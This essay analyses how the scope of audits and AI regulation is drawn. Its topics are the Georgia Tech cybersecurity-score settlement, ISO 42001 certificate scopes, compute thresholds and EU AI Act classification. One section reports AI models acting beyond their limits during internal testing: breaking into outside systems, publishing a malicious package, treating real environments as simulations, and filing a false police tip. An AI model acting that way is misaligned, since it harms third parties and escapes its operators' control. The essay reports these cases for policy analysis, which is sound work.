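Military contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information must follow NIST SP 800-171, a set of 110 security controls. They have to write a system security plan for each system that holds the information, score their own compliance out of 110 and report the score to the Department of Defense. According to the Department of Justice's *United States’ Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024), contractors could not win the relevant contracts without reporting a score. Because contractors assessed themselves, no outside assessor had to approve where they drew the boundary of the system being scored.

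Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, who worked on Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team, sued in 2022 under the False Claims Act. The act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and keep a share of what the government recovers. The government joined the case in February 2024 and filed its own complaint that August against the university and the Georgia Tech Research Corporation, the affiliate that signs the university's research contracts.

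The complaint relies heavily on sworn testimony from current and former staff. They said the office in charge of research contracts told the university's compliance team to produce a security plan and a score for the whole campus. The team had no campus-wide system to assess, because Georgia Tech had hundreds of separate IT systems and most labs ran their own. One member therefore wrote a model plan for a hypothetical lab that used all of the university's standard security measures. The team scored the model at 98 and reported that score to the Department of Defense on 3 December 2020, giving the scope as "enterprise".

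The team's former head testified that the team had assessed a "fictitious environment", something like a virtual lab. Georgia Tech's former chief information security officer, who approved the plans of individual labs, said that practically all of them differed from the model.

The government concentrated on the Astrolavos Lab, which did cyber-defence research for the Air Force and for DARPA, the military's research agency. It alleged that the lab had no score of its own and, until December 2021, ran no antivirus software except copies preinstalled on some machines. The lab's director had called installing antivirus software a "nonstarter" in a 2019 email. The research corporation's general manager testified to warning colleagues that officials would take the campus figure for Georgia Tech's overall score. The government alleged that Georgia Tech submitted the figure anyway and had not corrected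 it three years later.

The case also includes a more ordinary kind of scope narrowing. The lab adopted its own security plan in February 2020, but the Department of Justice's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology* states that the plan wrongly left out some of the laptops, desktops and servers that the rules covered. According to the complaint, researchers could also take laptops out of the lab and use them on unprotected networks. The omitted machines therefore mattered to anyone assessing whether the lab's data was safe.

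The campus score had a different flaw. Its stated scope was very broad, but its actual scope was empty. "A lab that adopted all our standard measures would score 98" may well have been true, but it would have stayed true however badly the real labs behaved, like any claim about a system with nothing in scope. The word "enterprise" turned it into a claim about the whole campus. Someone checking a scope statement should therefore ask which actual machines it covers, not only whether it sounds comprehensive.

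A Georgia Tech spokesperson told The Record in 2024 that the complaint was "entirely off base", that the government had told the university the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions, and that no data had leaked. According to *School's Back in Session* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the university moved to dismiss the case, arguing that it was doing "fundamental research", to which the requirements did not apply. It also argued that the government had not adequately alleged that the university's statements were false, that the university knew they were false, or that they were material, meaning capable of influencing payment. The Justice Department replied that "common sense alone" supported materiality, since the military was paying Georgia Tech to develop technology against cyberattacks.

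The complaint's account weakens the argument about fundamental research, which could have been strong because a score matters less if the contract did not require the controls. According to the complaint, Georgia Tech staff suspended invoices for one of the lab's contracts in December 2021, after they learned about the missing antivirus software. They did so because, according to an internal email, the contract contained the cybersecurity clause and billing the government might amount to a false claim. The lab installed the software within days. The absence of a leak is a weaker justification for the score, because an official who relied on the 98 would have been misinformed about the lab's security whether or not anyone had broken in.

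No court decided between these arguments. The Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* announced a settlement on 30 September 2025, under which Craig and Koza would receive $201,250. It repeated the allegation that the score of 98 did not apply to any actual system that would handle protected defence information under a contract, but stated that the claims were "allegations only" and that nobody had determined liability.

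Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) notes that Georgia Tech admitted no wrongdoing and that the government required no corrective action. The university said the government had mischaracterised its commitment to cybersecurity and that it was pleased to avoid the distraction of litigation. The two contracts at issue were worth more than $30 million, and the settlement was less than 3% of that. The Justice Department did not explain the sum, but it may have doubted its case, or both sides may have wanted to avoid a trial.

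The testimony is good evidence of how staff produced the score, since several people involved described the process similarly under oath. It is weaker evidence of fraud, because the government chose which passages to quote and Georgia Tech never had to answer them at trial.

### Superficial evidence is a different failure

A report can mislead even when its scope is adequate. In *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026), auditors complain about software vendors that promise SOC 2 reports within weeks or even hours. The auditors welcome software that can collect evidence directly from a client's systems, but they worry that vendors also send clients to accounting firms that sign off on large numbers of reports and may do little checking of their own. Terry O'Brien of Schellman described reports so alike that only the client's logo changed. Another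 worry is that rushed auditors take the client's word for things they should test.

The quoted auditors work for established firms that compete with these high-volume ones, so they have a commercial interest in complaining. The vendors reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Neither point shows how many of the quick reports are bad.

Thin evidence is a problem of depth and fabricated evidence is a problem of honesty, and both are separate from scope. Suppose Larkfield commissions a SOC 2 report on every service it runs, but the auditor only asks staff whether they follow the rules. The bank would see that the API was in scope but learn very little about it. A more sceptical auditor would fix that report, but could not make up for one that left the API out.

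Outsiders can find it hard to tell poor evidence from a misleading scope. Craig and Koza accused Georgia Tech of fabricating its score, but its staff said they had carefully assessed a real document. That document did not describe any real lab. A check on the quality of the staff's scoring might have found nothing wrong, but asking to see the campus network would have exposed the problem immediately.

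### How common misleading scopes are

Cases like Georgia Tech's are a poor guide to how common misleading scopes are, because outsiders hear about one only when it is exposed. Exposing Georgia Tech's took two insiders with detailed knowledge and a law that rewards whistleblowers, the False Claims Act. That law concerns government money, so it offers no comparable reward to an employee who knows that a software company's SOC 2 report omits its weakest product if only private customers rely on the report.

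The number of similar cases doesn't help much in estimating how common scope problems are. Arnold & Porter counted Georgia Tech's settlement as the fourteenth under the Justice Department's initiative against cybersecurity fraud, and the whistleblowers' lawyer told Report on Research Compliance that her firm had more than a dozen further cases under seal. But these cases concern cybersecurity failures in general, and many may not involve scope. The counts also lack a denominator, such as the number of contractors that reported an accurate score.

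Confidentiality makes the successes of security audits as hard to see as their undetected failures. Companies normally give SOC 2 reports only to customers and other specified parties. The National Audit Office notes that there is a public version, SOC 3, but it omits the details of the auditor's tests. An ISO 27001 certificate may be public while the statement of applicability behind it is not. Researchers can study the few full reports that organisations choose to publish, but an organisation is unlikely to publish a report if the boundary it drew for the audit would embarrass it.

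The harm done by narrow scopes is also uncertain. Arnold & Porter note that the government did not allege that the lapses at Georgia Tech led to any breach. To connect a narrow scope to a breach, an investigator would have to show that the attackers got in through a system outside the certified boundary and that someone had relied on the certificate for that system. Even then, auditing the system might not have stopped the attackers.

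Zeltser and Sensiba explain how a company could draw a misleading boundary but give no figure for how many do. To estimate this, a researcher could sample certificates, identify those that cover less than the whole company, and find out what customers had taken them to cover. Counting the certificates alone would overstate the problem, since a certificate for one product is adequate for a customer who buys only that product.

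## Deciding which AI models and deployments are covered

When a software company certifies only one product, its customers can compare the certificate with its product list. The developer of a general-purpose AI model can leave a model out for reasons that are harder to see from outside. Suppose a developer, Larkfield, trains a new model and doesn't want it assessed. It could certify only its business products and offer the model to consumers. It could call the model "experimental", or "not frontier", meaning not among the most capable. It could keep the computing power used in training just below a legal threshold, or argue that an older model is so similar that the old assessment still applies. It could also keep the model inside the company. Any of these choices may be legitimate, but in each case Larkfield makes the initial decision about whether the model is covered.

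### What ISO 42001 certificates name

The closest thing AI companies have to a shared certificate is ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI that ISO and its sister body IEC published in December 2023. According to CEPA, a think tank, the standard requires a company to decide who is responsible for its AI, assess the risks, record its decisions, and monitor its systems' performance so that it can deal with problems. Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits.

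These bodies certify a developer's AI management system, not its models. The system is the AI equivalent of the security management system in ISO 27001. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* acknowledges that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. One certified developer might therefore test whether each of its models will help with fraud, while another records the risk as low and runs no tests. EY CertifyPoint warns on a Google quality management certificate, issued under a different ISO standard, that the certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance" about the organisation's performance, because auditors work from samples. The same warning would apply to ISO 42001 certificates.

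Companies tend to announce more than their certificates cover. Elmer (2025), in *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*, writes that the certification validates that the firm's "AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements", but a footnote gives the scope as "limited to the Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI". Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, report that the audit took under three months and found no non-conformities, and that the result validates IBM's Granite models as aligned with best practice for safe AI. The auditor had certified the management system for Granite, so a bank would be mistaken, though understandably, to take the certification as a finding that Granite refuses to help fraudsters.

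The companies also define their scopes quite differently. Some, such as Microsoft (*ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*) and Salesforce (*ISO 42001:2023*, 2025), publish them on compliance pages. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives its scope in a blog post by Patil, *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Oracle announced several certified management systems at once, and Anthropic mentions its certificate in a help article about its commercial products.

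| Company | What the published scope names | What it does not name |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | The Free, Pro and Max consumer plans, which have a separate page |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; under another certification, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | OpenAI's own training of the models that Azure offers |
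| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | Google's work on models before they reach those products |
| AWS | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Other AWS services that use AI |
| IBM | Granite language models | Products that other firms build on Granite |
| Salesforce | Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI | Any individual model |
| ServiceNow | Agents, tools and utilities that use its own and other firms' models | The other firms' development of those models |
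| Oracle | Five management systems, for cloud AI, health, life sciences, business applications and NetSuite | AI outside those product groups |

The right-hand column lists what a reader might wrongly assume is covered, though a company may since have added some of it or certified it separately. Nearly every scope consists of things customers buy. Schellman, which audited IBM and Oracle, says clients generally build the scope around customer-facing services because customers asked for the certificate, though they can choose a broader scope. This is a sensible way to serve customers, but it means a research model or an internal tool will rarely appear, because no customer asks about it.

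Cloud platforms add another gap. Microsoft includes Azure's OpenAI models in its scope, though it did not train them. If a bank bought Larkfield's model through a certified cloud service, it would have some assurance about how the cloud company manages AI but none about how Larkfield trained the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI may be exceptions to the focus on products. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that both hold ISO 42001 certificates covering model development as well as products. This is hard to confirm from public listings. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date but no product scope. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is more helpful than most companies' pages because it shows which audits apply to each product, but it has no column for ISO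 42001 and no row for the consumer versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards. OpenAI may simply not have updated these pages, so a customer who cares should ask for the certificate itself.

### "Not frontier" and "experimental"

Many developers publish a report on each major model's capabilities and safety tests, called a system card or model card. No law required these cards in spring 2025, when two releases showed how easily a developer could use a label to delay or skip one.

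OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said that none would follow because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Yet GPT-4.1 scored higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks, as Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4.1*, and coding skill matters for some risks, such as help with cyberattacks.

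OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported that the company's head of safety systems called the safety considerations substantial but different from those for frontier models. GPT-4.1 offered no new way of interacting and was less capable than o3, which OpenAI had already released with a system card. The company also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page where it promised to publish internal test results more often.

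The comparison with o3 is a good argument. If a developer has assessed a stronger model and found its risk acceptable, a weaker one with similar safeguards probably adds little risk. But OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so the first users could not have made the comparison. OpenAI also decided alone what "frontier" meant, and readers who disagreed had nobody to appeal to.

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about timing. Google released it on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that Google had already done safety testing and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, and outside experts complained that it contained too little about dangerous capabilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open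 letter of breaking promises it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring them.

Google labeled the model "experimental" but gave it to paying subscribers at once and to free users within days. The label is a fair description of a product that may change or break, and it would be a fair reason to delay a report if only a few testers had access. But the risk depended more on what the model could do and how many people could use it than on how finished it was.

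Both labels matter less today because some laws attach duties to the release itself. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" (quoted in Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a report when a developer makes a new frontier model available to others, and it defines "frontier" by computing power. SB 53 does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer could still describe a small trial that way, but hardly a release to the general public.

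### Computing thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it roughly correlates with capability and a developer can estimate it before testing the model. The EU's AI Act has two levels. The lower level covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A recital (an explanatory passage in the act's preamble) treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as general enough. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a simpler indication, more than 10²³ operations plus the ability to generate language, images or video. The higher level covers models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, and its developer then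 has to assess and reduce such risks.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, must also have exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature had passed a version based on how much a developer spent on computing, but amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for operations and revenue.

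A common approximation for training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. If Larkfield trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, it uses about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is 90 times the Commission's indication for a general-purpose model, 10% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and far below California's. Suppose Larkfield then improves the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good answers, and spends another 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the EU now presumes systemic risk.

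Larkfield could avoid the presumption on paper by counting only the computation used in the first stage of training. That would be wrong under either law, because the EU act refers to the cumulative computation used for training and SB 53 expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the omission might go unnoticed, since most developers of leading models do not publish these figures. When a model is close to a threshold, even an honest estimate may put it on the wrong side.

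The threshold can also cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU Code of Practice, which developers can use voluntarily to comply with the act, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of part of the code, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider capabilities as well as compute, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

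A compute threshold can also miss capable models. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with much less computation. New York's legislature had addressed this by including some distilled models in the version of the bill it passed in June 2025.

Testing what a model can do would be more direct than measuring the compute used to train it. Burden and colleagues propose testing performance in four areas, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and combining the scores to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The method is meant to be hard for developers to manipulate, but they leave the pass marks open and show that the pass mark and averaging method affect which models qualify. A developer that runs the tests would also have some influence over the result. Compute is a cruder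 measure of danger, but it is harder to misreport once a regulator can inspect the training records.

### Likeness to a model already judged safe

A developer that has signed the Code of Practice must do a full assessment of systemic risks at least before it puts a model on the market. Even for a model above a threshold, it may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

The code goes further for what it calls "similarly safe or safer" models. The developer first chooses a reference model, which must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the full process with an acceptable result. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies, for a given risk, if it meets three conditions:

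- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- No known difference in design, capabilities or safeguards should materially increase the risk.

The main benefit is that the developer can skip the independent external evaluation the code otherwise expects. So outsiders do not examine the models that the developer has judged to be like an older model.

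This is still much better than "not frontier" because it turns OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 into a claim that someone else can check, given the reference model, the benchmarks the developer used and the scores. It also applies to each risk separately, so a model that is no better than the reference model at biology but much better at coding could qualify for one risk and not another.

Exempting a new model from outside evaluation because it barely differs from a reference model can let small changes add up. Suppose the developer Larkfield treats a difference of half a percentage point on a benchmark as negligible and uses each new model as the reference for the next. After ten releases, the score could have risen by five percentage points without any single change counting as significant. Comparing every model with the last one that outsiders evaluated would prevent this.

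### Who can overrule the developer

The developer applies every one of these tests first. The tests differ mainly in whether anyone can correct the answer.

| Test | What puts a model in scope | Who can overrule the developer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | The developer includes it in the management system | The certifier, within limits |
| "Frontier" or "experimental" label | The developer's own usage | Nobody, unless a law or contract applies |
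| EU, general-purpose | Wide range of tasks; indicatively, over 10²³ operations | The Commission |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | The Commission |
| Similar-model provision | Failure to meet any of the conditions for similarity | The Commission's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | The state attorney general, through the courts |
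| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | The state attorney general, through the courts |

The EU's arrangement is the strongest. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue for an exception, but the Commission can refuse, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

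The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office expected developers to have already checked themselves against the general-purpose and systemic-risk criteria. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These channels matter for scope because a regulator can only question an omission it knows about, and it can easily overlook a model that no developer has reported.

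### Does EU law reach models that stay inside the company?

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within its own organisation, is the hardest case for all these rules. Sometimes it is only a stage before release. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. The Code of Practice covers such a model before release, because it calls for developers to assess risks throughout a model's life. The legal dispute is about models that a developer uses internally and may never sell.

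SB 53 explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, and to send summaries of their assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. The EU AI Act doesn't explicitly address internal use, so lawyers have to work out from its definitions whether it is covered.

Suppose Larkfield builds a coding agent on an unreleased model and gives it to its engineers in Dublin. The EU AI Act applies to anyone "putting into service" an AI system, which it defines to include supplying a system for the developer's "own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that internal deployment can fit these words. On that reading, the act covers the agent, but its duties on systemic risk apply to the underlying model, and only if Larkfield has placed that model on the market. Recital 97 supports applying them here, because it treats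 a developer's model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

The same recital exempts a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. On the natural reading, the exemption therefore does not help the developers of the most powerful models. A developer can reply that a recital only guides interpretation and cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

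The articles also give developers some good arguments. The act excludes systems and models made and used solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Larkfield could argue that a model used only to help train the next model fits that description.

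Pistillo tries to reconcile the provisions. On this reading, internal deployment brings a model under the act unless research is its sole purpose, but testing before internal deployment does not. This is persuasive for an agent that writes code for Larkfield's commercial products or screens its job applicants. It is less certain for a model that only does AI research. Such research is commercially valuable, so "solely scientific" sounds odd, but the act does not say that research must be unprofitable to qualify.

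Where the agent is used may matter even more. If only Larkfield's staff in California use it, their use is hard to describe as "own use in the Union". The act also covers systems whose output is used in the Union, and one could argue that code shipped in a European product is such output. A court might accept that argument for code the agent wrote directly, but not for a model that only helped to train another model.

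Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, concludes that companies cannot assume that AI they keep in-house is out of scope. That is sound advice for a developer's lawyers, but someone relying on an assessment should not assume that internal use alone means the EU has required anyone to assess a model.

### Models that acted outside the company before release

This legal puzzle matters because internal use is neither rare nor harmless. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its Claude models led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, where "led" means that a model did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Internal models also affected outsiders in incidents that summer.

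In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". A customer could have read every system card for OpenAI's released products and learned nothing about that model.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that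 their surroundings were real.

A second Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), described unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Police were angrier that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

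Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so adding unreleased models to the scope would not have been enough to cover the Philadelphia case. The gap was in how Anthropic used the model. An assessment would have had to include the company's own evaluations and the systems it ran them on.

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that rules which take effect only at public release do not address the risks of automated AI research. The incidents support them on timing, since the harm came before or apart from any release, but are weaker evidence that a broader scope would have prevented it. Anthropic already held an ISO 42001 certificate that, according to Bodkin and colleagues, covered model development, and an auditor checking management procedures could easily have missed one wrongly configured test. To catch the error, someone would have had to check whether the test environment was cut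 off from the internet.

Even under Pistillo's broad reading, EU law might not require that check, because that reading leaves testing before internal deployment outside the act. The act's testing exemption does not cover trials "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials, and Anthropic believed it was running simulations.

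## Deciding which uses are covered when they cannot be listed in advance

Once a model is in scope, someone still has to decide which of its uses the assessment covers. For most products, the manufacturer has already decided. A firm that sells a hedge trimmer tests it on hedges and writes instructions for trimming them. Product safety law therefore starts from the intended purpose, meaning the use the maker states for the product. This is sensible because the maker chose the blade, motor and guard for that use, and nobody could test a hedge trimmer against everything a person might do with it.

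A maker could exploit this rule by describing the purpose too narrowly, so safety law also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. The EU AI Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Someone will climb a ladder and use the trimmer on a high branch, so the maker should consider what happens if they drop it, but does not have to plan for misuse that no one could reasonably foresee.

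Both ideas work because a product's design limits what people are likely to do with it. The design of a general-purpose model sets few such limits. Larkfield's model can draft a wedding speech, rank job applicants or explain a blood test, and Larkfield did nothing in particular to enable it to rank applicants. The model's purpose is defined mainly by what Larkfield writes about it, and rewriting a web page is much easier than redesigning a guard. Considering foreseeable misuse doesn't help much either, because a model will attempt almost any task that someone can put into words. Almost every misuse is therefore foreseeable, and an assessor cannot test them all.

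### How intended purpose makes a system high-risk in the EU

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for lawful AI systems on "high-risk" ones. A system is a usable product, such as Larkfield's chat app, that includes the model as one component. It can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or because it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. For Annex III uses, an outside body currently has a role in that assessment only for biometric systems, so most providers will assess their own systems.

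None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

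Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider should decide whether its system is high-risk by looking at the purpose described in its instructions, advertising and sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. If that purpose includes a use in Annex III, the system is high-risk, even if no customer ever uses it that way. Otherwise, it is generally not high-risk under Annex III. The provider makes this judgement before it puts the system on the market, under the supervision of national authorities. Requiring a human to approve each decision does not change the classification, because the Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status.

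The provider of a high-risk system has to consider foreseeable misuse when managing risks, but foreseeable misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk. Larkfield therefore has two reasons to leave hiring out of its app's stated purpose. It avoids the duties attached to hiring tools and the duty to consider how people might misuse the app for hiring.

### Whether terms of service are enough

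Suppose Larkfield advertises its app as an assistant for every department of a company, shows a manager using it to shortlist applicants, and forbids hiring decisions in its terms of service. According to the European Commission, the prohibition would not keep the app out of the high-risk category, because a provider cannot exclude a use just by saying so if its overall presentation, examples or product positioning promote that use. Leaving out the prohibition would not help Larkfield either. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

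The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, which a provider can rebut only by taking clear and coherent steps to exclude them in all the relevant documents. The firm thinks this may be hard to do, since many providers mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

An exclusion can still succeed if it is clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. But the draft does not expressly require the provider to make the system refuse excluded uses. Larkfield could remove the manager from its advertisement, repeat the exclusion in every document, and keep selling an app that ranks any CVs a user pastes into it. A regulator might object that the exclusion was not genuine, but the draft's test mostly concerns how Larkfield describes the app, so an assessor who reads only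 the documents could find nothing wrong.

*General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, by abeldantas, a member of the forum that advises the Commission on the act, gives a stricter reading. On this reading, a provider must either comply with the high-risk rules or build a version that actually prevents high-risk uses. Abeldantas argues that developers can do this because they have already trained their models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. This shows that they can restrict a model, but hiring is harder to recognise than bomb-making. For example, "Which of these five letters is the most persuasive?" could come from a recruiter or an English teacher.

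Industry groups object that the draft guidelines would classify too many AI systems as high-risk, as Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* when the Commission's consultation closed in July. BSA, a software trade association, wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses so that intended purpose remains the test. This objection has merit, because the act defines foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose, and it would be odd if foreseeability alone could bring that misuse within it. In context, however, the sentence concerns providers that have already presented their system as suitable for almost anything without consistent limits. The Commission could meet the objection by repeating that condition in the sentence itself.

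The wording could change before adoption, and even then the guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Still, a developer that relies on a single line in its terms of service would be taking a considerable risk.

### How a provider can judge its own system exempt

Under Article 6(3), a provider whose system has an Annex III purpose can still avoid the high-risk category by showing that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's draft.

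| Condition | Could be exempt | Would not be exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Improving work a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Replacing it with a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, subject to proper human review | Looking for inconsistencies in completed eligibility checks | Also evaluating the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made the decisions |
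| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome for the particular case |

If a system meets a condition, the law treats its risk as low enough, although some risk may remain. The provider does not separately assess whether the system is dangerous. But a system can never qualify for the exemption if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or economic situation. If the bank that buys Larkfield's model used it to assess borrowers' creditworthiness, the bank could not claim the exemption by calling the assessment preparatory, because evaluating a person's economic situation is profiling.

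A provider might also try to split a high-risk task into components that each look harmless. One could extract figures from a loan application, another could summarise them, and a third could compare the summary with earlier cases. The European Commission would classify such components, including linked AI agents, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. BSA objects that a low-risk component should not become high-risk merely because another company builds it into something riskier. That objection is reasonable from a supplier that cannot see the finished product, but it would be a weak one from a provider that designed the whole system.

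A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market, and must register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand this documentation, re-examine the classification and impose penalties for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. The European Commission encourages customers to check the database before buying.

The 2026 amendments kept the registration duty, which the Commission had proposed to abolish, but providers no longer have to summarize in their entry why they consider the system exempt. They still name the condition they rely on, so a customer can see that a provider has claimed, for example, a "preparatory task", but has to ask the provider why.

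A provider that decides its system has no Annex III purpose does not have to submit even this shortened entry, because it needs no exemption. If Larkfield excludes hiring from its app's stated purpose, nobody searching the database will find an explanation of that choice. Providers that admit to a high-risk purpose and claim an exception must therefore register, while a provider can avoid registering by stating an artificially narrow purpose.

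### When a customer changes the purpose

Larkfield cannot control every later use, so Article 25 moves some duties to the firm that changes the purpose. Suppose the bank buys Larkfield's ready-made assistant for answering customers' questions and then uses it to decide who gets a loan. Annex III covers assessing creditworthiness, so the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must complete the conformity assessment. Larkfield is no longer the provider of that system.

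This puts the duties on the firm that knows how it will use the system, but Larkfield still holds much of the information needed to fulfil them. The bank can test whether the assistant treats similar borrowers alike, but it may know very little about the model's training or about failures Larkfield has already found. The European Union's amendments therefore specify what the original provider must give the new one, including sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant. They also allow fines for breaches of this duty.

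The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A prohibition in Larkfield's terms of service might therefore free Larkfield from helping the bank, even if it does not keep Larkfield's own app out of the high-risk category. The regulation does not explain how prominent or consistent a "clearly specified" restriction must be. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and these could apply the same standard for both purposes.

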